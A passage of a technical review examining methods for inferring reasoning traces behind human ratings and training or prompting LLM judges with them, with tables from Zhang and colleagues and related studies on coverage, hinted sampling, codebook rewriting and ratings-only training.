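A rater that ignores the story, writes a paragraph of plausible criticism and then picks a number from 1 to 5 at random has an acceptance probability of 0.2 for every item. The chance of at least one match in sixteen draws is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97 percent, so nearly every item would get an inferred trace. Since the number is independent of the criticism, α equals β, and the surviving traces are a random sample of whatever the rater writes. High coverage therefore does not prove that a generator captures the reasoning behind the ratings.

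When Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, they warned that tasks on which guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they called filtering out the bad reasoning an open problem. Guessing on their five-option questions was right 20 percent of the time, however bad the reasoning, and simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raised this to about 30 percent. A rater with a 30 percent chance of matching on each draw would find at least one match for 99.7 percent of items at *k* = 16. A comparable trick for ratings might be to give longer stories higher scores.

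The risk shrinks quickly as the number of possible answers grows.

| Possible answers | Chance that one random guess is right | Chance of at least one match in 16 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 50% | 99.998% |
| 5 (a typical rating scale) | 20% | 97% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 42% |
| 1,000 (whole numbers from 0 to 999) | 0.1% | 1.6% |

For this reason, a match means much more in mathematics than on a rating scale. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that, of 50 correct answers checked from the model LaMDA on grade-school math problems, only one came from incorrect reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a free-form answer is hard to reach by coincidence, and that bad reasoning behind right answers is more likely on tasks where the model picks from a few options.

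Phan and colleagues found that right answers for wrong reasons were much less common on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tasks. In one multiple-choice question, loquats are the cheapest fruit at a stand and plums cost less than apples. The model wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which is false and would make apples the second-most expensive. It then chose the correct option, that plums are the second-most expensive. Such accidents are common when there are only three options. A math problem is usually harder to get right by accident. In a puzzle about the lengths of surnames, the model counted five letters in "Grey" and later failed to add two letters back, and the two mistakes canceled out.

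With enough draws, a model can reach the right answer by luck even in mathematics. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a small model 8,192 tries at each problem in a probability test set, and it got every problem right at least once. The test set had only 30 distinct answers. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even on AIME 2025, whose problems are much harder.

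Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the draws is right. For ratings, a minimum of one half would require at least 8 matches out of 16. The random rater would achieve this on 0.7 percent of items, down from 97 percent under ordinary coverage. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar case for requiring repeated success, because a guesser with five options gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million attempts.

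Consistent matches rule out random guessing, but a generator can produce them without using the story. For example, a generator that gives every story a 3 matches every story with a gold rating of 3 on every draw. Shuffling the gold ratings among the stories and computing the measure again can reveal this. If the result hardly changes, the generator's ratings depend little on the story.

### When an inferred trace is a fair draw from human reasoning

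Let *h* stand for the probabilities that describe human raters, as *p* does for the generator, and treat traces that give the same reasons as the same trace. Then *h*(*z* | *x*, *y*) is the mix of reasons among people who would give the item *x* the rating *y*. An inferred trace is a fair draw from human reasoning if the generator's posterior equals this mix. By Bayes' rule, that is true exactly when

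*p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = *c* · *h*(*z* | *x*) · *h*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

for every *z*, with the same constant *c* throughout. In words, among all the ways of reaching a 2, the generator has to use each reason in the same proportion as people do. If 70 percent of the readers who would give the genie story a 2 object to the scene changes, then 70 percent of the traces that end in a 2 have to object to them as well.

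The generator doesn't need to give a 2 as often as people do, because a difference in overall harshness changes only the constant. A generator that rates too generously can still provide fair draws, though it will need more attempts. But even a fair draw is only a reason that some reader might have had for this rating, and the reader who gave it may have had a different one.

We can't test the assumption with ratings alone. If we replaced every complaint about scene changes in any generator's traces with a complaint about the ending, and left the ratings unchanged, its acceptance probabilities, coverage and agreement with human ratings would stay the same, even though its reasons would be different.

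The assumption might be roughly true, since models learn from a lot of human writing, including reviews in which people explain their opinions. But the results of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models share a standard for subjective ratings that differs from people's, so they may well also share a different mix of reasons.

### How showing the rating changes the distribution

In label-conditioned sampling, the generator is given the gold rating before it writes, so its traces come from a different distribution, *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*). Yao and colleagues point out that *q* is not equivalent to the posterior, although the notation makes them look alike, and Zelikman and colleagues wrote *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) for the rationales that their model produced with a hint. The posterior follows by Bayes' rule from what the model does when it isn't given the rating, whereas *q* describes what it writes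 when asked to justify one.

The check that Zhang and colleagues add changes the distribution again. If the second model reaches *y* from an explanation *z* with probability *v*(*y* | *z*), the explanations that pass follow a distribution proportional to *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) · *v*(*y* | *z*). In the genie story, suppose the second model reaches a 2 from the reader's reason 90 percent of the time and from other reasons 30 percent of the time. If the hinted generator uses the reader's reason in 20 percent of its explanations, the share after the check is 43 percent, as before. If it uses that reason in 60 percent, the share is 82 percent, and if it uses it in 5 percent, the share is 14 percent. Nothing in probability theory makes one of these cases more likely than the others. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that the hinted distribution "may be a better search space for rationales", but only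 an experiment can show whether it is.

With the hint, coverage also no longer indicates overlap. When label-blind sampling fails on an item, that is a sign that the generator's reasons seldom lead to the human rating. When the prompt includes the rating, the item gets a trace, and researchers miss this sign unless they also draw some samples without the hint.

In theory, researchers could correct for the hint by giving each trace a weight proportional to *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) / *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*). Phan and colleagues tried a training method based on such weights, and in some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty. Each weight is a product of factors, one for every word or part of a word, and most are slightly below 1, so long rationales tend to get tiny weights. Careful tuning sometimes prevented the shrinking, but the hinted model then learned to copy the known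 answer onto unrelated reasoning.

Another option is to train the hinted model to stay close to the unhinted one. According to *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025), the usual penalty for diverging discourages reasoning that would be improbable without the answer, but it doesn't ensure that the hinted model produces all the reasoning that would be probable. For example, a hinted generator could explain every rating of 2 with the same complaint about incoherence. Each explanation would be plausible, but the hinted generator would never give the other reasons that it often gives for a 2 when it hasn't seen the rating.

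## Experiments on agreement with human ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained small open models on the inferred traces and also used the traces to rewrite codebooks for commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't change. In both experiments, agreement with human ratings improved on average. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the traces, because some of the necessary comparisons are flawed or missing. In 2026, other researchers trained a judge on ratings alone, and it improved a great deal.

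### Five datasets and eight rating tasks

The experiments use five collections of human ratings.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Rating tasks | Ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA | Short stories | Three crowdworkers | Complexity, engagement | 10,245 of 19,008, over all six criteria |
| Kaggle essays | Student essays | Expert graders | Overall quality | All 17,307 |
| SummEval | Machine-written news summaries | Three experts | Consistency with the article, fluency | 5,645 of 6,400 |
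| WMT 2020 | Chinese-to-English translations | Three professional translators | Overall quality | 6,934 of 19,950 |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot answers | Three to five trained raters | Correctness, helpfulness | All 21,362 |

The filter for disagreement among raters removed 46 percent of HANNA's ratings and 65 percent of the translation ratings. It doesn't apply to the essays and chatbot answers, which have a single combined score. The filter applies to both training and test items, so the results for stories, summaries and translations only measure agreement on items that raters agreed on fairly closely.

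### Training small raters on the traces

For the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had built on Qwen3 and that already reasons before it answers. They trained a separate copy for each of the eight tasks. Each copy receives the codebook and an item, and learns to predict the inferred trace and then the rating. The quantity that training reduces is

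−log *p*(*t′*, *y* | *x*) = −log *p*(*t′* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *t′*)

The first term on the right measures how badly the model predicts the trace, and the second measures how badly it predicts the rating given the trace. A trace may have a couple of hundred words and the rating is a single number, so nearly all of the training teaches the model to reason like the generator.

During training, they checked the model on a separate validation set and kept the version with the highest Kendall's tau. The table shows tau on the test items, with an asterisk for each statistically significant improvement over the untrained model. The last two columns are from additional experiments, one with traces from GPT-4o and one without traces.

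| Task | Untrained | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss traces | GPT-4o traces | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.463* | 0.460* | 0.326 | 0.329 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.179 | 0.118 | 0.166 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322* | 0.240 | 0.259* | 0.283* |
| Summary consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.243 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.306 | 0.341 | 0.167 |
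| Translation | 0.171 | 0.260* | 0.256* | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.162 | 0.297* | 0.263* | 0.187 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264* | 0.295* | 0.252* | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.280 | 0.237 | 0.191 |

With traces from DeepSeek-R1, average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281. If there were no ties, this would mean the model puts 64 percent of pairs in the same order as people, up from 60 percent. ICC3 rose from 0.265 to 0.391, and the mean squared error fell from 2.193 to 1.752. Traces from gpt-oss led to almost the same average tau, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular generator.

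Tau rose on seven of the eight tasks, and the rise was significant on five with DeepSeek-R1 traces and on four with gpt-oss traces. On summary consistency, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces ranked the summaries better, but its mean squared error was 3.476, up from 2.904. These results are more mixed than Zhang and colleagues' claim that across all tasks the trained models "achieve significant gains over the original model".

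On story engagement, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048, so the trained model's ranking was almost unrelated to the human one. Zhang and colleagues call this an outlier. They tested tau only for improvements, so a missing asterisk doesn't indicate whether the fall was larger than chance would produce. They suggest that the engagement data may have contained too few good examples. But the complexity ratings come from the same workers and the same pool of stories, and complexity had the largest gain, so the size of the dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tau on engagement also fell in the model trained on ratings alone, so the traces aren't the only cause either. Another possible explanation is that the generator interprets engagement differently from HANNA's readers.

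On engagement, the other two measures improved although tau fell sharply. ICC3 rose from 0.289 to 0.364, and the mean squared error fell from 1.939 to 1.364. This can happen when a model stops making a few very large errors but gets worse at ranking middling stories, because tau counts every pair equally while the other two measures depend heavily on extreme values.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama-based model of the same size, and average tau rose from 0.151 to 0.216. But on story complexity, the Llama model's tau fell from 0.324 to 0.315. Much of the large gain on that task in the main experiment therefore seems due to the Qwen model's low starting score. On summary consistency, the Llama model's mean squared error more than doubled, from 1.782 to 4.018. The results for essays, translation and the two chatbot tasks are more reliable, because DeepSeek-R1 traces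 led to significant gains in tau on all four with both models.

GPT-4o produces no separate passage of reasoning before it answers, and its traces were about half as effective as those of the two reasoning models. They raised average tau by 0.040, compared with 0.084 for DeepSeek-R1, and their gain was significant on only two tasks.

### Rewriting the codebook

Training requires access to a model's weights. For models without such access, Zhang and colleagues used the traces to write a better codebook:

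1. Take ten inferred traces for each rating level. Have a language model condense them into step-by-step instructions that someone without training could follow, leaving the rubric as it is.
2. Take fifty traces for each level, and have a model list the critiques in each one, such as a complaint about an incoherent plot.
3. Turn each critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Group the critiques into clusters, and keep those nearest the center of each cluster.
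4. Have a model rewrite the rubric on the basis of these critiques.

The third step deals with remarks in a trace that don't explain its rating. A good story can have a weak ending, so a trace that ends in a 4 may include a complaint that would suit a 2. Keeping only the most typical critiques should remove many of these remarks.

The old codebook for complexity described a level 2 story as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new one describes the story's elements as "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Under the new instructions, the rater also looks for characters, events, plot, themes and setting, then checks whether these are developed and connected. This is closer to the rubric HANNA's workers had, which listed concrete features to count. Some of what the traces added may therefore already have been in the human raters' instructions.

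The new codebook for complexity, printed in full in the appendix, appears to contain a mistake. An instruction near the end is to "Rate solely based on the Engagement criterion". Either someone mixed up two codebooks while assembling the appendix, or the prompt included this instruction.

Zhang and colleagues gave the old and new codebooks to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In one example, people had given a complexity rating of 2 to a story with a teacher, a child, snow and a mysterious "gift". With the old codebook, Claude rated it 1 because it read like disconnected fragments, while DeepSeek rated it 3 because the strange shifts in time and ambiguous dialogue seemed to add complexity. With the new codebook, both models first listed the story's elements, found them underdeveloped and rated it 2.

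In the next table, the first three numeric columns give the average tau between the four models and people. The last three give agreement among the models, measured by ICC3.

| Task | Tau, old codebook | Tau, DeepSeek-R1 traces | Tau, gpt-oss traces | ICC3, old codebook | ICC3, DeepSeek-R1 traces | ICC3, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.428 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.613 | 0.700 | 0.771* |
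| Story engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.391* | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Student essays | 0.421 | 0.491* | 0.459* | 0.560 | 0.602* | 0.554 |
| Summary consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.177 | 0.405 | 0.501* | 0.417 |
| Summary fluency | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.352 | 0.395 | 0.370 |
| Translation | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.356 | 0.633 | 0.672* | 0.689* |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.354 | 0.370* | 0.378* | 0.578 | 0.649* | 0.628* |
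| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.366 | 0.390* | 0.376 | 0.615 | 0.636* | 0.604 |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.361 | 0.341 | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.607 |

Codebooks based on DeepSeek-R1 traces raised tau on every task and increased the average from 0.316 to 0.361. Codebooks based on gpt-oss and GPT-4o traces increased the average to 0.341 and 0.339, respectively, but both lowered tau on story complexity.

The asterksks for tau show whether the models improved consistently. They come from a test that compares four pairs of numbers, one pair per model. This is why a gain of 0.016 on chatbot correctness is significant while a gain of 0.084 on story complexity isn't. The test doesn't account for how the results might change if someone ran the rewriting again and got a different codebook.

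One additional experiment gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. For story engagement, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of traces per level used for the instructions and the rubric. Tau was 0.370 with 5 and 20 traces, 0.380 with the usual 10 and 50, 0.396 with 20 and 60, and 0.363 with 30 and 70. The largest setting did worst, although they describe the pattern as improvement followed by a plateau. All four codebooks beat the original's 0.303, so the gain on engagement looks real. But their scores differ by up to 0.033, almost as much as the average gain over all tasks, so small differences in the table may be noise.

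Zhang and colleagues also tested the new instructions with the old rubric, and the old instructions with the new rubric, on three of the tasks. For engagement, either change alone gave nearly the whole gain, with a tau of 0.372 for the instructions and 0.380 for the rubric. On chatbot correctness, the new instructions alone reached 0.374, slightly higher than both changes together, while the new rubric alone reached 0.359. On summary consistency, the new rubric helped more than the new instructions (0.185 compared with 0.168). They conclude that each half helps where the original codebook was weak, which seems plausible, although the differences on the last two tasks are small.

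The new codebooks also made the models agree more with one another on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that this effect was strongest on fairly objective tasks such as translation and chatbot correctness, but agreement rose more on story complexity than on either of those. On engagement, agreement among the models fell from 0.883 to 0.810. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had encouraged a bias that all the models shared. Consistent with this, the models' average ICC3 with people rose from 0.514 to 0.559 at the same time. The old codebook produced far more agreement among the models than between the models and people, as we'd expect if the models share a standard for subjective questions that differs from people's.

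For the same reason, higher agreement among models is weak evidence that a codebook is better. All four models would agree almost perfectly if they used a codebook to count the words in a story, but that would not make the codebook better.

Even with the original codebooks, the large models had a higher average tau (0.316) than the small trained models (0.281). The small models did better on the two summary tasks. On fluency, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces reached 0.319, while the large models reached only 0.192 even with a new codebook.

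### Training on the ratings alone

To test whether training helps because of the traces or because of the many human ratings, Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen-based model on the ratings without the traces. Its average tau was 0.191, slightly below the untrained model's 0.197, and they conclude that the traces are "an essential component".

But this control also stopped the model from reasoning. The original model writes out its reasoning before giving a rating, whereas the ratings-only model learned to answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the loss of reasoning when the model rates new items. If they are right, the experiment shows that a reasoning model needs to reason, but not that it needs traces that end in human ratings.

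Switching off reasoning can by itself make a model a worse judge, as it did for the small models that Jayarao and colleagues tested. This effect may have offset whatever the ratings-only model learned from the ratings.

The control also differs in its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a single ratings-only model on all the tasks, but a separate trace-trained model for each task. Pooling the tasks may have helped the ratings-only model by giving it more examples, but it may also have hurt the model by making it learn several rubrics at once.

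The results for individual tasks are less one-sided than the average. The ratings-only model's tau rose on story complexity, essays, summary consistency and translation, where it did about as well as the models trained on GPT-4o traces, or slightly better. It did much worse on fluency and the two chatbot tasks, with tau well below the untrained model's. A general problem with training without traces would probably have affected the tasks more evenly, so the pooling may be partly responsible for these drops.

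A fairer control would train a separate model for each task, starting from a model that is used to answering directly. Another option is to let the model reason in its own words and reward it when its rating matches the human one.

### A judge trained without traces

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment in which training on ratings alone worked well. The ratings came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 philosophical critiques of short arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, and rating a short one took about 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951.

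One argument in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Cooper gave this critique a 0, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too, and Cooper gave it a 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, after a long step-by-step explanation of why it was devastating.

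Cooper and colleagues measure how well a model ranks critiques of the same argument. A pair in the right order gets no penalty, and a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the two human ratings. The error for an argument is the total penalty divided by the number of pairs, and the final figure is the average over all arguments. For example, if three critiques have human ratings of 1.0, 0.3 and 0, and a model swaps the first two, the error is 0.7 / 3, or 0.23. Over the whole dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and the best model in 2025, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

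*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trains Qwen 3.6-27B to read an argument and a critique and produce a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The model's score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives to each. The training did not use inferred traces. The paper explains that it left out reasoning because training on it would require good human reasoning for each critique, which takes experts far more effort than a rating.

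After three passes through the training data, the model ranked new critiques better than it had before training on all five splits of the data. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. On one split, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758. A run of twelve passes on that split lowered it to 0.0532, even though the model trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343. The other four splits have no twelve-pass result.

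The model could have achieved some of this improvement without understanding the arguments any better. Cooper and colleagues warn that critiques by language models are disproportionately weak and that the long ones they wrote themselves are nearly always strong, so a judge could do well by recognizing who wrote each critique. Much of the improvement came from weak critiques written by models. One split had 58 of these with an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The untrained model gave 29 percent of them a score of at least 0.9, and the trained model gave none of them a score that high.

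To test for this, the experiment also used reworded critiques. The improvement persisted, which rules out explanations based on exact wording. A cue that survives rewording, such as a kind of mistake that models typically make, could still play a part. Translations into Mandarin gave weaker results at first, and on two of the five splits the trained model did worse than the untrained one. After twelve passes, the error on the Mandarin version of one split was 0.0547, nearly as low as in English.

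*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that a judge can match human annotations by using a shortcut. Two models trained on answers alone learned to name the step that annotators had marked as the failure in a record. Both named it correctly in at least 310 of 311 new records, while the larger one had managed 51.4 percent before training. But their answers depended on where the reasoning in the record stopped, which is unrelated to what went wrong.

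### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation can be confirmed. One possible explanation is the loss function, which training minimizes. The usual choice, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gives the correct rating. Suppose the correct rating is 4, and two models each give it a probability of 0.4. Model A puts the remaining 0.6 on 5, and model B puts it on 0. The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92, for both, although B's mistake is much worse.

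*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* replaces the single correct digit with a bell curve around the expert's rating. If the expert's rating is 4 and the curve has a width of one point, for example, the target would be about 40 percent for 4, 24 percent each for 3 and 5, and 5 percent each for 2 and 6. This counts a near miss as partly right and allows for some uncertainty in the expert's rating.

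*TRACT* (2025) addresses the same problem while keeping the reasoning. It adds the ordinary loss on the trace to a squared error on the expected score. Rater A's expected score is 4.6 and rater B's is 1.6, so their squared errors are 0.36 and 5.76. *REAL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where the model tries out its own reasoning instead of copying a trace. A researcher could therefore use the same kind of loss with and without traces, which would make the comparison much cleaner.

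Expected scores also help with ranking. A model that answers in whole numbers on a five-level scale gives many items the same score, so it can't put those items in order. An expected score is a weighted average, so it can separate two such items by giving one 3.4 and the other 3.7.

But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary training on labels has also worked well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 examples of chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the scores alone and answering without reasoning, improved from 41.7 to 87.8.

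The starting model probably matters more. Even before training, Qwen 3.6-27B did almost as well without reasoning as with it, with errors of 0.108 and 0.100. Reasoning seems to contribute little to this task. When Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without reasoning, it helped some and hurt others, and the differences were mostly small. Zhang and colleagues' small model was built to reason first. When it had to answer without reasoning, it did worse than before training on three of their eight tasks, not counting engagement, which got worse under every method.

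The ratings differ too. One careful expert supplied most of the ratings for the philosophical critiques. The research organization Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark based on them, reports an estimated ceiling of about 0.85 on a model's correlation with the expert ratings. The estimate comes from about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. HANNA's workers spent a minute or two on a pair of stories. A few hundred consistent ratings may teach a model more than thousands of noisy ones. gpt-oss-120b, which always scored with randomness turned off, was probably more consistent than any person.

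Several cleaner comparisons favor traces, so I don't take the evidence to mean that they are useless. Liu, Yu and colleagues could train on the labeller's actual reasoning because their labeller was a model that writes out its reasoning. In picking the better of two answers, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 94.8 percent accuracy when trained with this reasoning and 90.0 percent when trained on labels alone. Before training, the same model had scored 85.0 percent with reasoning and 79.8 percent without. The advantage was about 5 points both before and after training, so it may come from reasoning as such more than from the content of the traces.

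They also ran the kind of control that the work on human ratings lacks, in which models reasoned in their own words and received feedback only on how close their score came to the label. Agreement reached 85.1 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 86.0 for one with 8 billion. Models that had first learned from the labeller's reasoning reached 85.9 and 89.3, so the real reasoning added about 1 to 3 points. Inferred traces would probably add less in the same setting, although they might help more where labels are few and noisy.

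*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports another close comparison, on questions where the sources conflict. Two models were each trained on the same 862 examples, once with traces and once with answers alone. Both models did better on every measure when trained with traces, with only 3 to 6 percent more data.

Other studies suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task and the model's size. In *Aletheia* (2026), where models pick out correct code, thinking traces made little difference to small models but were essential for larger ones. *RRC* (2026) found no noticeable loss on some benchmarks when its reward model went without them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed tests, but judges that gave only an answer led to better results in seven of eight matched comparisons when used to guide the training of other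 models.

### Two missing comparisons

The codebook experiment has no control without traces. Zhang and colleagues could have asked the same language model to make each codebook more explicit without giving it any traces. If that codebook had done as well, the gain would have come from longer and more concrete instructions. A second control could have given the model items and their human ratings, but no traces. If the codebook based on traces beat both controls, that would be good evidence that the reasoning in the traces contributes something.

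Some evidence suggests that a detailed rubric can help a lot by itself. Jayarao and colleagues gave their judges a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench. With reasoning switched off, the rubrics raised the largest model's average accuracy from 79.1 to 84.0 percent. Its accuracy on safety questions reached 95.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent when it reasoned without a rubric. Liu, Yu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each question, based on the question and the general scoring rules. These rubrics raised an untrained model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they had an unfair advantage because gpt-oss-120b also supplied the gold scores. Neither team used filtered traces.

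The training experiment has no run with unfiltered traces. In such a run, a small student model would learn from the first trace that DeepSeek-R1 writes for each item, whatever rating it ends in. The human ratings would then have no influence on the traces, and the student would only be imitating a much larger model. If it still reached an average tau of about 0.28, the filter, and therefore the human ratings, would have added little. If it stayed near 0.20, the filter would be responsible for most of the gain. The paper's tables also omit DeepSeek-R1's own agreement with the human ratings, which would show whether the student had learned anything beyond how its teacher already rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues did remove the filter in one test of their generative reward model, but with preference labels rather than human ratings on a scale.

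A test by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, comes close to this question without answering it. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote several arguments about which of two answers was better, and they discarded every argument that reached the wrong choice. From the rest they selected one argument per question, either at random or by a score:

*R*\* = (average word probability in the reasoning) × (average word probability in the answer)

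Arguments score higher when the model is likely to generate them and when they lead it to assign high confidence to its choice. Chen and colleagues then trained three smaller models on each selection and tested them on RewardBench.

| Model | Untrained | Random matching argument | Argument with the highest *R*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
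| Qwen 2.5 14B | 82.3% | 88.8% | 89.6% |

Choosing by score added less than one point for every model, so keeping the first match, as Zhang and colleagues do, probably loses little accuracy. Randomly chosen matching arguments added between 4 and 11 points. But these student models don't normally reason at length before answering, and they were learning from a larger model that does, so its unfiltered arguments might have given them much of the same gain.

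## Experiments that show the model the human rating

A generator that sees the human rating can write a trace for almost every item, including those on which label-blind sampling fails. But it starts from the conclusion, while a rater trained on these traces has to judge new items without knowing the rating. Reasoning that only justifies a given rating may not help the rater much. Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off on three of their rating tasks. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics, product reviews and models that judge chatbot answers.

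### Codebooks made from post hoc explanations

Zhang and colleagues showed a model the gold ratings and had it explain them. They checked the explanations with a second model and used those that passed to rewrite three codebooks. They then compared the rewritten codebooks with the originals and with codebooks made from native traces, the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced without seeing the rating.

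| Task | Tau, original | Tau, native traces | Tau, post hoc | MSE, original | MSE, native traces | MSE, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.330 | 2.044 | 1.525 | 1.743 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.376 | 1.920 | 1.724 | 2.275 |
| Summary consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 2.861 | 2.591 | 2.533 |

The post hoc codebooks raised tau by an average of 0.018 over the three tasks, and the native ones raised it by 0.038. On engagement, the post hoc codebook achieved about a third of the native gain. Its tau of 0.330 is also lower than those of all four engagement codebooks that Zhang and colleagues made from different numbers of native traces (0.363 to 0.396), so native traces probably work better on this task. On the other two tasks, the two kinds of codebook differ by only 0.006 and 0.016, too little to interpret.

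The worst result is the squared error on chatbot correctness, which was 18 percent higher with the post hoc codebook than with the native one, even though tau improved slightly. A likely explanation is that the post hoc codebook made the models too harsh or too lenient overall. Neither tau nor ICC3 penalizes a constant shift in ratings, and the two codebooks did about equally well on both measures (ICC3 was 0.484 for the post hoc codebook and 0.485 for the native one). If the native codebook caused no such shift, a shift of about 0.7 points would account for the whole difference in squared error. The post hoc codebook would then still be suitable for ranking answers, but not for deciding which ones are correct enough to use.

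Zhang and colleagues write that the post hoc codebook "significantly outperforms the original codebook on both tasks", although their table has three tasks and doesn't mark statistical significance. They discuss stories and summaries but don't mention the larger error on chatbot answers. Their conclusion that the method also works for models with hidden reasoning is plausible for ranking, but the gains on stories and summaries are small enough to be noise.

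The experiment also leaves out coverage, the main advantage of showing the model the rating. A codebook needs only about sixty traces per rating level, which label-blind sampling can usually supply. Coverage matters more when researchers train a model on thousands of traces.

### Training on hinted reasoning

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested how much their generative reward model gains from training on hinted critiques, which are written with the best answer named in the prompt. They trained versions without the hinted critiques, without the non-hinted ones, and without either. The table shows how accurately each version picked the best answer on four benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning.

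| Critiques used in training | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted and non-hinted | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Non-hinted only | 83.0 | 63.8 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Hinted only | 82.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Neither | 81.5 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |

The last version had no sampled critiques at all, although the paper's name for it, "w/o Rejective Sampling", suggests that only the filter was removed. The effect of the filter therefore remains untested. The second row also seems to contain a small error. The overall score is the mean of the four benchmarks, which would be 67.7 for that row, but the paper lists 68.0.

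Adding hinted critiques to the non-hinted ones improved the results on every benchmark. Liu and colleagues conclude that the non-hinted critiques matter more, and suggest this is because hinted critiques sometimes take shortcuts. But they sampled three times as many critiques without hints, so the difference may come from the amount of data. They also noticed the shortcuts mainly on reasoning tasks, yet training on hinted critiques alone did slightly better than training on non-hinted ones alone on PPE Correctness, where answers are verifiable.

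They argued for adding reinforcement learning partly because of the shortcuts. In this stage, the model writes critiques without a hint and gets a reward when its scores identify the right answer. Reinforcement learning reduced the advantage from earlier training on sampled critiques from 2.7 points to 1.2.

Hints had a larger effect when Zelikman and colleagues taught a weak model to add. The model had to write out a sum column by column, and the hint was the correct total. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and got 32 percent of two-digit sums right after one round. After sixteen rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on sums without any working. Zelikman and colleagues don't say whether the sixteen rounds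 included hints, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the hints contributed to the final accuracy.

On everyday-knowledge questions, training with hints raised the model's unaided accuracy on the training questions from 69.7 to 78.2 percent. Some of this gain may be memorization, since the model had trained on hinted rationales for the same questions. But accuracy on new questions also rose by 3.7 points, so some of what the model learned generalized.

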